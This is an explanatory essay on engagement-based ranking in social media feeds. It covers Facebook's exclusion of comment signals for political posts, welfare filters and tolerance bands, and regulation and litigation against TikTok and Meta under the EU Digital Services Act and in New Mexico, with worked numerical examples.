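An invented example shows how the rule affects a feed. It uses Facebook's 2018 point values, 1 for a like and 30 for a long comment, but leaves out the multiplier for how close two people are.

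| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a long comment | Usual score | Score under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocative political post | 4% | 3% | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Informative political post | 10% | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The informative post overtakes the provocative one, as the staff would have hoped. But it drops from half the photo's score to a fifth of it, although nothing is wrong with the post, because removing a positive term from one category of posts lowers the whole category. A platform that wanted only to reorder political posts could multiply their remaining scores by a constant. With a factor of six, the informative post would come first of the three with 0.60 and the provocative one last with 0.24. Facebook wanted less politics overall, so it had no reason to do this.

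### What followed, and whether it lasted

People surveyed during the tests said they saw less content they didn't find valuable. Facebook applied the change worldwide in July 2022. Techdirt reports that the change reduced use of the service and that the company accepted the loss. Facebook had refused to accept such a loss in 2020, when Stepanov proposed a wider change to how it ranked reshared posts. The published accounts don't include a measure of well-being. An effect on the average user would have been hard to detect anyway, since by Meta's count political content made up less than 3% of what people saw.

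In late 2021, Zuckerberg and Meta's board went further and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Views of publishers that Facebook rated as high-quality then fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell. The share of Americans who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed at about 60%. The company eventually backed away from the most aggressive version of the plan. These side effects are evidence against demoting a whole subject, but only weak evidence against excluding a signal, which Facebook had done separately.

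Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, measured the combined effect of Meta's changes from outside the company. They compared reactions to 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations with reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of sports leagues and shops. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news fell by 78%, while reactions to the other pages rose by the same percentage. The news organisations had not cut back on posting, so the ranking is the most likely cause. The study can't separate the effect of excluding signals from the effects of demoting sensitive topics or of Meta's other changes to news in those years.

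Talaga and colleagues also found that low-quality sources lost the most, which seems to contradict the internal research. Both may be right, since Talaga and colleagues counted reactions over several years and used outside ratings of quality, while the internal research counted views during a particular campaign.

Meta reversed its approach to political content in January 2025. According to its *Our Approach to Political Content*, last updated in September 2025, the company now treats political posts more like any others and may recommend them from accounts people don't follow. Reactions to news increased after the reversal, especially for low-quality sources, but the data end five weeks later and reactions had already begun to recover around the 2024 election, so the reversal may not explain the whole increase.

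It is unclear whether predicted comments and shares count toward ranking again. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* raised this question at the time and argued that it mattered more than the end of Meta's fact-checking programme, which got most of the attention. A company can drop an exclusion as easily as it adopted one, and outsiders may not be able to tell.

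### Filtering before ranking

A filter removes items below some threshold of benefit, and the system ranks the rest by engagement. Unlike a floor on average well-being, the filter applies to each item, so good items can't make up for a harmful one.

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, test filters on recommendations for places to go after work, such as restaurants and museums. The benefit of an outing is what the person gets from the activity minus the cost of travel in time and money. A popular restaurant across town may match someone's tastes and still leave them worse off than the café next door. Uğurel and Yabe propose two filters:

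- **Probability filter:** recommend a place only if the chance that its net benefit is at least zero reaches a threshold α.
- **Regret filter:** recommend a place only if its expected benefit is within a set distance of the best available option.

The system uses its usual signals, such as popularity and ratings, to rank the places that pass. If none pass, it recommends nothing and people choose for themselves.

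To test the filters, Uğurel and Yabe simulated 250 travellers in an invented city for 60 days. The recommender learned from their feedback for 59 days, and the results are from the last day, averaged over five runs. In the "perfect knowledge" row, the recommender knows every traveller's tastes exactly.

| Recommender | Average net benefit | Outings with a net loss | Recommendations withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
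| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% |
| Usual ranking | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% |
| Probability filter, α = 0.3 | 0.214 | 25.6% | 56.3% |
| Probability filter, α = 0.6 | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% |
| Regret filter | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% |
| Perfect knowledge | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% |

Uğurel and Yabe say that the filters close about two thirds of the gap between the usual ranking and perfect knowledge, but their figures give about half, which is still a large gain from a simple rule. Even with the regret filter, 31.3% of travellers still did worse than they would have without a recommender, compared with 39.7% under the usual ranking.

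Stricter filters weren't always better. With the probability filter, the average benefit peaked at thresholds of about 0.3 and 0.6 and then declined, and at 0.9 the system withheld every recommendation. The best regret filter was loose, with its limit at the 95th percentile of the regret that the usual ranking produced.

Uğurel and Yabe also prove, under certain assumptions, that an intermediate threshold is best. Write p for the chance that at least one place passes, μ for the average benefit of the recommendation when one does, and o for the average benefit when people choose for themselves. Then:

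average benefit = p · μ + (1 − p) · o

Raising the threshold increases μ but lowers p. Suppose o is 0.05. With no filter, p is 1 and μ might be 0.10, for an average of 0.10. A moderate filter with p = 0.6 and μ = 0.35 gives 0.23. A strict one with p = 0.1 and μ = 0.60 gives only about 0.11, because nine times out of ten people are on their own and get only 0.05. A filter helps only when the items it removes are worse than whatever replaces them.

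The proof applies only if the unfiltered recommender already does better than people's own choices, and it predicts a single peak. The two peaks in the simulation are probably noise, since they differ by less than the typical variation between runs.

A strict probability filter also removes good items that the system is unsure about. Suppose the expected benefit of an outing is 0.5. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a net benefit is 69%, and the outing fails a 70% threshold. If more feedback halves the standard deviation, the chance rises to 84% and the outing passes. New users, whom the system knows least about, therefore get the fewest recommendations.

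The simulated travellers reported how satisfied they were after the outings they accepted. Real viewers seldom answer surveys, so a filter on a video feed would have to rely on much weaker estimates of satisfaction, and a high threshold would remove more good videos by mistake. The filter's effect also depends on what replaces the removed videos. If nothing passes and the feed stops, a user who was watching on impulse may be glad of the interruption, but it would also cut short sessions that other users were enjoying.

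### Well-being first, engagement second

Under strict priority, the platform compares items on well-being and looks at engagement only if they tie. No amount of engagement can then make up for any loss of well-being. Suppose a platform could predict both for three videos:

| Video | Well-being | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 0.712 | 0.10 |
| Cookery | 0.711 | 0.90 |
| Celebrity quarrel | 0.400 | 0.95 |

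The lecture comes first because its well-being score is 0.001 higher, although the cookery video is nine times as engaging. If well-being scores have three decimal places and are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about one pair in a thousand ties, so engagement almost never affects the order. Ties are common with coarse scores, like the three-point ratings in the Twitter simulation by Milli and colleagues, so engagement often decides the order there.

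Real predictions are also far too noisy for such small gaps to be decisive. If predicted survey answers have a correlation of 0.2 with real ones, a post whose predicted answer is 0.1 standard deviations higher than another's gets the better real answer only about 53% of the time. That slightly favors the post with the higher prediction, but few users would want a much duller feed in exchange for so small an advantage.

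A tolerance band solves this by treating small differences as ties. For each slot, the platform finds the highest well-being score among the remaining items, then picks the most engaging item whose score is within a fixed distance of it.

| Width of band | First video | Well-being given up | Engagement gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lecture | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Cookery | 0.001 | 0.80 |
| 0.35 | Celebrity quarrel | 0.312 | 0.85 |

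The band lets the platform trade some well-being for engagement again, but its width limits how much. If the width is 0.05, each slot can lose at most 0.05 of predicted well-being, however engaging the alternative. A width of 0.35 is large enough that the platform goes back to ranking these videos by engagement.

A band limits how much well-being a platform can give up, but it sets no minimum on the engagement gained in return. If a fourth video had well-being of 0.670 and engagement of 0.901, it would rank above the cookery video under the narrower band, and the platform would give up 0.041 of well-being for 0.001 of engagement. Using a weighted sum to choose among the items inside the band would prevent this.

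The platform also has to measure the band from the best remaining item, not between each pair. Suppose three posts have well-being scores of 0.70, 0.66 and 0.62, and engagement rises as well-being falls. With a pairwise band of 0.05, the second post ranks above the first and the third above the second, but the first ranks above the third, so no order satisfies all three comparisons.

### Proposals to rank by long-term value

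Several groups have published similar rules for platforms to adopt. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the recommendations of 16 experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre. The experts want every platform to offer at least one feed optimised for "long-term value to users", and to make such a feed the default for minors. Outside the United States, they would make it the default for everyone, because constitutional protection of speech is less of an obstacle there.

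They use "long-term value" to mean what users want when thinking carefully and looking ahead, which is closer to stated preference than to well-being. Platforms could learn about it from users' settings, surveys, the accounts people choose to follow, or predictions based on these. Engagement signals could stay in the score, but a platform couldn't cite engagement alone as proof of value.

A platform that doesn't know enough about what benefits minors would have to give them a non-personalised feed. Moehring and colleagues hope this would push companies to find out, since personalisation is valuable to them. However, a non-personalised feed can still rank by engagement, for example by showing everyone the day's most-liked videos.

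The 2023 design code from the University of Southern California's Neely Center goes further on engagement. It asks platforms to optimise for quality instead of engagement, especially in important conversations, and to respect what users say they want even when their behaviour suggests otherwise. The center's managing director, Ravi Iyer, who used to work at Meta and was one of the 16 experts, described the code in an interview, *A Design Code for Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2023). *Blueprint on Prosocial Tech Design Governance* (Schirch, 2025) uses the code as a starting point for minimum standards and proposes certifying platforms that exceed them, as environmental schemes do for buildings.

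### Objections and replies

Some users lose content they like. Facebook's research found that most people wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting, and that their main complaints were about divisiveness and misinformation. Iyer proposes letting users' stated preferences override the default, and in 2024 Meta added a setting for people who wanted more politics. But the default still determines what most people see, which is a good reason to exclude a signal without demoting the whole subject.

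A second difficulty is that people disagree about what "quality" and "value" mean. According to the USC Neely Center's *Introducing the Neely Center Design Code for Social Media*, the code avoids this problem by relying on users' judgements, so nobody has to decide which content is good. That works for a rule about users' preferences, but a rule for "important conversations" still requires someone to decide which conversations are important, as Facebook had to decide which posts were political.

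Iyer concedes that there is no established way to measure quality and warns that vague terms let companies comply in name only. *Better Feeds* has the same weakness, because it lets each platform choose its own measures of long-term value and lists daily use as an option, so a company could present retention as benefit. Moehring and colleagues would check such claims with outside surveys of regret and with published, independently audited holdouts lasting at least a year. These checks would help, but people may regret using an app because they feel social pressure to be there, not because of how it ranks content.

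People can also disagree about which signals to use. *Better Feeds* gives a long comment as an example of a signal that shows what a user wants more clearly than a click or a like. Facebook relied heavily on long comments in 2018, but in 2021 it removed predicted comments from its ranking of political posts. A signal that takes effort may be misleading for political posts even if it is reliable for other topics, such as recipes.

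Creators can respond to an exclusion by pursuing the signals that still count. In the model by Milli and colleagues, giving a signal zero weight ends all effort to inflate it but leaves the reward for inflating the others. If the exclusion covers only one category of content, such as politics, creators can also move outside that category. The Psychology of Technology Institute gives the example of influencers who mix self-improvement advice with aggression and traditional ideas about gender. A filter for political posts might miss some of this content. Excluding the signal for all content would cover those posts too, but would also affect harmless conversations between friends. Survey answers from randomly chosen users are harder to inflate, so they are a safer replacement than another kind of click.

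Finally, a platform that gives up engagement may lose users. Moehring and colleagues reply that experiments with other rankings have found only low to moderate losses of engagement, and that satisfaction may rise over a year even if use falls at first. One experiment they cite, Piccardi and colleagues' test on X, changed feeds for only a week. Facebook's rule did reduce use, and a company that adopts such a rule alone risks losing users to rivals. Schirch argues that minimum standards would prevent this unfair competition by holding every company to the same rules. The Neely code takes no position on whether companies should adopt its standards voluntarily or governments should require them.

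## Legal limits on engagement-based ranking

Regulators, legislatures and courts have begun to limit how far platforms can trade users' well-being for engagement. Most of their measures either make platforms pay for harm or regulate features around the feed, such as notifications, rather than the ranking score itself. The table groups the main measures by how they work.

| Type of measure | Example | Effect on the ranking score |
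|---|---|---|
| Price on harm | The $567 million that a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay | None directly, though the risk of further claims may lead a company to change its weights |
| Removing features | The European Commission's call for TikTok to phase out infinite scroll | None, but users may find it easier to stop |
| Changing defaults | Hidden like counts for teenagers in New Mexico | Little or none |
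| Requiring certain signals or weights | The Commission's demand that TikTok rely on what users say they want | Changes the terms in the score |
| Banning a feed for a group | New York's and California's laws on personalised feeds for minors | Rules out a personalised score for that group unless a parent consents |

The Commission's demand is the most direct attempt so far to change how a large platform calculates its ranking score, but it is part of an accusation that TikTok can still contest.

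### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, each must assess at least once a year the systemic risks that its service creates, including risks from its recommender system. Serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being is one of the listed risks. Article 35 then requires the platform to reduce these risks by measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective, as Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*

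Neither article sets a weight for well-being or a minimum level of it. The company chooses its own measures, and the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, judges whether they are good enough. This lets the Commission act on harms that lawmakers didn't foresee. But a company can't be sure in advance what level of harm is acceptable, and the Commission has to argue what is acceptable case by case.

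The Commission can issue preliminary findings, which set out the suspected breach, after it has opened formal proceedings against a company and investigated. According to IT-Online, the company can then examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, while the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission can rule that the company has broken the law only after these steps, and can then fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

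The maximum fine might not always deter a company. In Facebook's 2020 experiment, a partly chronological feed reduced time spent by 20%. If revenue fell in proportion, a single fine of 6% would cost the company less than the change. The Act also allows the Commission to charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply with a decision, which makes delay more expensive. Milder changes to a ranking should cost far less than 20%, so the threat of a fine is more likely to persuade a company to make them.

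### Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

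Both of those signs are also measures of engagement. A team that judges changes by visits and time spent would record a rise in either as a success, but the Commission expects the team to examine it as a possible symptom of harm. As the two-selves model shows, the team can't tell which it is from the numbers alone, so a platform that takes the duty seriously also needs other evidence, such as surveys of regret or sleep.

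The Commission also found TikTok's safeguards weak because users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents needed time and skill to use the parental controls. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok would have to test such breaks, since sleep reminders on a Chinese short-video platform increased late-night use.

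TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that it would challenge them by every available means.

The Commission made a similar accusation against Facebook and Instagram in July 2026. These findings are also preliminary, so the headline of Moon's report of 10 July 2026, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*, overstates them. A final decision could accept, narrow or drop the findings.

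### The case against the "For You" feed

On 6 November the European Commission shifted its focus from the features around TikTok's feed to the recommender behind it. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even material about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission objects that the system treats repeated watching or liking of such videos as "positive signs of interest", according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

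A simple invented example shows how a small difference in behaviour can fill a feed. Suppose 5% of a user's videos are about sadness, the user watches them for 1.5 times as long as other videos, and the system sets the next round's mix in proportion to viewing time. Then:

odds of a sad video after n rounds = starting odds × 1.5ⁿ

The share of sad videos rises to 29% after five rounds and 75% after ten. If the user refreshes the feed, the share returns to 5%, but with the same viewing habits it reaches 75% again after another ten rounds. The system predicts viewing time correctly throughout, and a filter that checked each video separately might not flag any of them.

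Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that European Commission investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They analysed around 20,000 with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and used internal documents and data. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, that "not interested" stops working after a while, and that TikTok's methods for varying the feed are ineffective.

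Officials want TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want rather than on implicit signals such as viewing time. Every term in TikTok's leaked 2021 formula predicted engagement, so TikTok would have to change how it scores videos to meet the demand. The officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social network's engagement-based recommender, and that they knew of no similar action elsewhere.

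Such a change would be hard to make, because few people use the controls for stating a preference and most never answer a survey. TikTok would have to ask users more often, or predict their answers as Facebook does for Reels, which would bring some engagement data back into the score. A user in distress may also sincerely ask for more sad videos, so a score that matched stated preferences perfectly could still lead some people into a rabbit hole.

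TikTok has rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The company can now review the evidence and answer it.

Isola notes that the findings also have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. Officials acknowledged to reporters that other platforms create rabbit holes and said they were looking beyond TikTok.

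Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, of the case of a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group, or holdout, of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The case does not show that the changes would have saved him. But once a company has good reason to think that a feature prevents serious harm, withholding it from millions of people to measure its effect is hard to defend.

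### A proposed rule on children's feeds

In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision.

If courts read "solely" literally, the rule would change very little. In the earlier example, post A had engagement of 0.9 and well-being of −0.5, and post B had 0.5 and +0.2. A score that weighted well-being at 0.01 would not rely solely on engagement, but A would still rank above B, with 0.895 to B's 0.502.

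If a law required a minimum weight, a platform could cancel it out by raising the scale of its engagement predictions. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to fix the scale of every other term as well, and revise the rule each time the platform changed a model.

A limit on what users see would be harder to evade. If no subject could exceed 20% of a feed, the limit would take effect in the fourth round of the example, whatever weights produced the feed. An outsider could check compliance with test accounts. According to Martin, one official said the testing in the TikTok investigation hadn't really required the exact algorithm.

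The limit would also have drawbacks. It would apply to someone who wants a feed full of chess as well as to someone watching video after video about weight loss. Restricting it to harmful subjects would exempt the chess player, but someone would have to list those subjects, and software would have to recognise them. A person's video about recovering from an eating disorder might count towards the limit even though it helps people.

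### What New Mexico won from Meta

American states have mostly gone to court instead of waiting for new laws. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. According to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice, the state based its case on the company's design choices and public statements, not on what users posted.

A jury heard the first part of the case in February and March 2026 and found that Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. According to *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026), the jury based the penalty on an estimate of how many people under 18 had used the platforms but would have stayed away if they had been properly informed of the risks. It counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Since the penalty was for misleading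 the public, Meta could avoid another one by describing the risks accurately, without changing any weight in its ranking.

In the second part of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance, which in New Mexico means an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. At trial, Meta had compared itself to a factory to argue that a court may order a polluter to stop its emissions but not to close. The judge accepted the comparison, treating Facebook and Instagram as the factory and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as its pollution.

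The judge found that Meta used engagement-maximising recommendations for everyone, including teenagers. According to an internal presentation from June 2023, "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". Arvind Narayanan, the state's expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could instead give safety and well-being more weight, ask users more often what they value, rely less on implicit signals and measure value over the long run. He had found that Meta's experiments were usually very short.

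The judge nevertheless refused to order any changes to the design of Meta's algorithms. The table shows what he did and did not require for users under 18.

| Part of the service | Order |
|---|---|
| Push notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, except for messages from connections and urgent alerts |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Total use | At most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram together |
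| Recommending accounts | Never recommend a minor's account to an adult who isn't already connected to it |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change |
| Ranking of content | No change |

The limit of 90 hours a month equals three hours a day. According to evidence from the trial, the heaviest 1% of teenage Facebook users in New Mexico spent at least 290 minutes a day on the platform, or about 145 hours a month. The limit would cut their use by at least 38%, but would not affect anyone who stays below three hours a day. Meta can still rank by engagement within the limit.

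The rule on recommending accounts applies to a recommender system, although the judge described his order as granting no relief on algorithms. It works like a filter, prohibiting the system from showing a child's account to an unknown adult regardless of predicted engagement. A Meta employee wrote in 2020 that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules. Because the harm was specific enough for a court to define in one sentence, a strict rule against it was much easier to write than one about well-being in general.

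### Whether a payment changes the feed

The judge also ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likens this to paying for an environmental clean-up, because the money is meant to remedy continuing harm rather than compensate the state for past losses. The state had asked for 15 years of funding, but the judge allowed five and reduced the amount further because other companies share the blame.

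Meta had 195,453 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024, so the fund comes to about $2,900 per teenage user, or $580 a year for five years. That is a substantial sum, but Meta owes the same amount whichever ranking it uses, so the ranking that was most profitable before the order is still the most profitable.

A payment changes which ranking is best for the platform only if it depends on future harm. Suppose a platform earns 1 cent from showing an extra video that the user would rather not have watched. If it must pay 2 cents for the harm, it is better off not showing the video. But if it has to pay in only one case out of ten, the expected cost is 0.2 cents and it will show the video anyway. The charge would have to exceed 10 cents to change that decision. Lawsuits are uncertain and slow, so awards must be large to have the same effect as a small, reliable charge.

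The New Mexico judgment may still influence rankings because of what it suggests about later cases. Social media companies face public-nuisance claims from over 40 states and more than 1,300 school districts, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*, a Reuters report. Meta could reduce its exposure to these claims by changing its ranking, publishing clearer warnings, or winning on appeal, but only changing its ranking would alter the trade between engagement and well-being.

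Meta has said it will appeal, which would pause the five-year period if the company posts a bond. The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects the process to take "months, if not years" and said he would ask for the money to be paid in the meantime, News From The States reports. The safety measures would apply only to children in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline to introduce them (PBS, 2026).

### Los Angeles, Tennessee and the cases that follow

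In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing apps that harmed young people and for failing to warn them. The jury awarded $6 million to the plaintiff, identified as Kaley. Both companies said they would appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026).

The award is tiny for companies of this size, and the verdict did not specify what they should change. It matters because there are many similar claims. A thousand awards of the same size would cost $6 billion. However, the companies would contest each one, and a jury might find that another plaintiff's problems had different causes.

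Tennessee is one of eight states that sued Meta in their own courts, and its trial was under way in early August. Meta was also preparing for a federal trial later that month in Oakland, California, against the first four of 29 states that had sued it together. These states allege that Meta knowingly designed features of Facebook and Instagram to addict children.

A settlement can also bring changes without a ruling. TikTok has settled a case in Alabama, but Commission officials told reporters that the agreement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own proceedings.

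### Bans on personalised feeds for minors

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both passed in 2024, forbid platforms to give minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Roughly, this is a feed that selects or orders users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. A platform can still show posts from accounts the minor has chosen to follow.

The definition depends on personalisation, not on engagement or harm. A feed that ranked posts by predicted survey answers would count as addictive if its predictions used the viewer's history, even if it made teenagers happier. A list of the day's most-liked videos would be allowed, because it is the same for everyone. This rule is easier to check than one about weights, because an inspector can test whether two accounts with different histories get different feeds. But it gives a platform no reason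 to develop a better personalised feed for minors, except to persuade their parents to allow it.

New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, and she published a draft in September 2025. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, brought the first court challenge, against California's law. It argued that the law violated the free-speech guarantee in the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block the feed provisions. It reasoned that whether a personalised feed counts as speech depends on how each platform's algorithm works, so NetChoice couldn't bring the claim on behalf of all its members. Individual companies could still bring their own challenges.

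The appeals court did block California's rule that platforms must hide like counts from minors by default, so it and Judge Biedscheid reached nearly opposite results. He ordered like counts hidden because he considered them only loosely connected to content, and left personalised feeds alone because changing them would affect what people see. New Mexico's courts don't have to follow that appeals court, so both rulings can stand until a higher court resolves the disagreement.

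### Rights to switch a feed off

Laws for adults usually give them a choice of feed instead of banning engagement-based ranking. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Australia has proposed a right to opt out of algorithmic feeds.

A right to opt out of personalised ranking lets people who like their personalised feeds keep them, and it does not require proof that those feeds are harmful. But very few people change a default, and those who most need a different feed may also be the least likely to choose one, if they are watching on impulse. Someone who switches to a chronological feed may see more posts from untrustworthy sources, as users did in Facebook's 2020 experiment. A feed ranked by users' stated preferences would be a more useful alternative, but a right to opt out does not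 require companies to build one.

### Free speech and Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 and the First Amendment are the main legal reasons for American courts to hesitate before ordering a platform to change its feed. Section 230 protects platforms from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. The First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate a platform's own speech, which may include its choices about what to show.

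Biedscheid ruled that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the nuisance claim, because the state was suing over its platforms' design, not over posts. But he declined to order changes to the recommendations, partly because doing so would probably violate both Section 230 and the First Amendment. A company can therefore owe money for the effects of a design even if the court does not believe it can order the company to change it. Torrez welcomed the judgment but complained that decades-old laws still limit his office, according to KANW (2026).

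The two defences are in tension. In one of the decisions Biedscheid relied on, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expressive activity and that Section 230 therefore did not cover them. But if a feed is the company's own expression, the company has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection. A company that describes its ranking as a neutral response to users has a better case under Section 230 and a weaker one under the First Amendment.

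Ranking by engagement alone may be the easiest kind of ranking to regulate. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about which posts to promote or remove under its own standards as protected speech, but expressly left open whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. Adding quality terms to a ranking score involves more editorial judgement, so it may give a platform more legal protection. That could encourage better ranking, but it could also let a company use a few minor quality terms to defend a feed driven almost entirely by engagement.

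European officials answer the free-speech objection by saying that their case against TikTok isn't about removing content. Anyone can still post about sadness or dieting, or search for those posts. This is a good reply to the censorship charge, but ranking still determines how many people a post reaches. When Facebook demoted sensitive topics, donations through its fundraising tool fell, though nobody had been forbidden to ask for money. A rule about repetition that applies to every subject would be easier to defend than one that singles out particular subjects.

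### Proving harm

Meta's experts testified in New Mexico that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. The judge preferred the state's witnesses, who had considered the evidence as a whole. One of them, Zachary Ward, analysed the state's 2023 survey of school students, adjusting for other factors the survey had recorded. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of all those with a concern.

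An estimate of this kind depends heavily on how much of the difference between heavier and lighter users is due to social media. By a standard formula in epidemiology, where e is the share of people exposed and R is how many times as likely they are to have the problem because of the exposure:

share of cases caused = e(R − 1) / (1 + e(R − 1))

If half of all teenagers are heavy social media users and heavy use makes a problem 1.5 times as likely, heavy use causes 20% of cases. But if half of the extra risk arises because unhappy teenagers turn to social media, heavy use makes the problem only 1.25 times as likely and causes 11% of cases. Adjusting for family circumstances or bullying helps, but can't fully separate the effect of social media use on unhappiness from the effect of unhappiness on social media use.

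The legal test is less demanding than this dispute suggests. Under New Mexico's jury instructions, a cause need not be the only explanation for a harm, but it must be significantly linked to that harm. Biedscheid held that, even setting the percentages aside, Meta's practices would very probably increase anxiety, depression and lost sleep. He accepted that genes, family and neighbourhood affect teenagers' mental health, but said that a company is responsible for making an existing problem worse.

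This reasoning is a stronger basis for ordering payment for harm than for ordering changes to ranking. Ward's figures cover social media as a whole, across all companies and features, so they don't measure how much of the harm would disappear if Meta halved the weight on predicted comments. The experiments that have tested rankings found average effects on well-being close to zero, though they were not designed to study teenagers. To set weights, a court would need evidence of their effects, which only the platforms can easily produce. The Digital Services Act deals with this by requiring companies to assess the risks themselves, so the Commission can treat a poor assessment as a breach in its own right.

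### Checking compliance

The New Mexico judge objected to the state's requests on algorithms on practical as well as constitutional grounds, calling them "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He refused to appoint a child safety monitor for much the same reason, since the monitor would have had to decide both what to measure and what level was acceptable. Meta must instead report on its compliance twice a year, and the state can return to court if it finds a breach.

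This objection is to the wording of the requests, so better wording could meet it. A court has no way to measure whether a company has obeyed an order to "prioritise well-being", but it could check whether the company had kept to a limit on how much of a teenager's feed one subject can fill, or had surveyed a random sample of teenagers each quarter and published the results. Neither requirement would guarantee better mental health.

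Biedscheid also worried that restricting only Meta would damage its business and send teenagers to other platforms. He had authority over only one company in one state, and he thought legislatures and government agencies should deal with features used throughout the industry. The EU's duties, by contrast, apply to every platform above the size threshold, so a company that changes its ranking to comply should not lose users to rivals of similar size, provided the Commission enforces the duties against them too.

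Slow enforcement is a weakness in Europe. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on the feed. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026) counts these as the fifth set of preliminary findings against the company. It complains that TikTok has faced no far-reaching consequences and argues that the Commission could already intervene. The Act allows temporary measures before a final decision in urgent cases. Using them would protect users sooner, but the Commission would have to impose changes before TikTok had fully answered the evidence.

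Officials say they spent the time building tools to test recommender systems and can reuse them on other platforms. They keep the methods secret so that companies can't tune their feeds to pass, but this also prevents independent researchers from checking whether the tests measure harm or merely repetition. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing its methods once it has replaced them.
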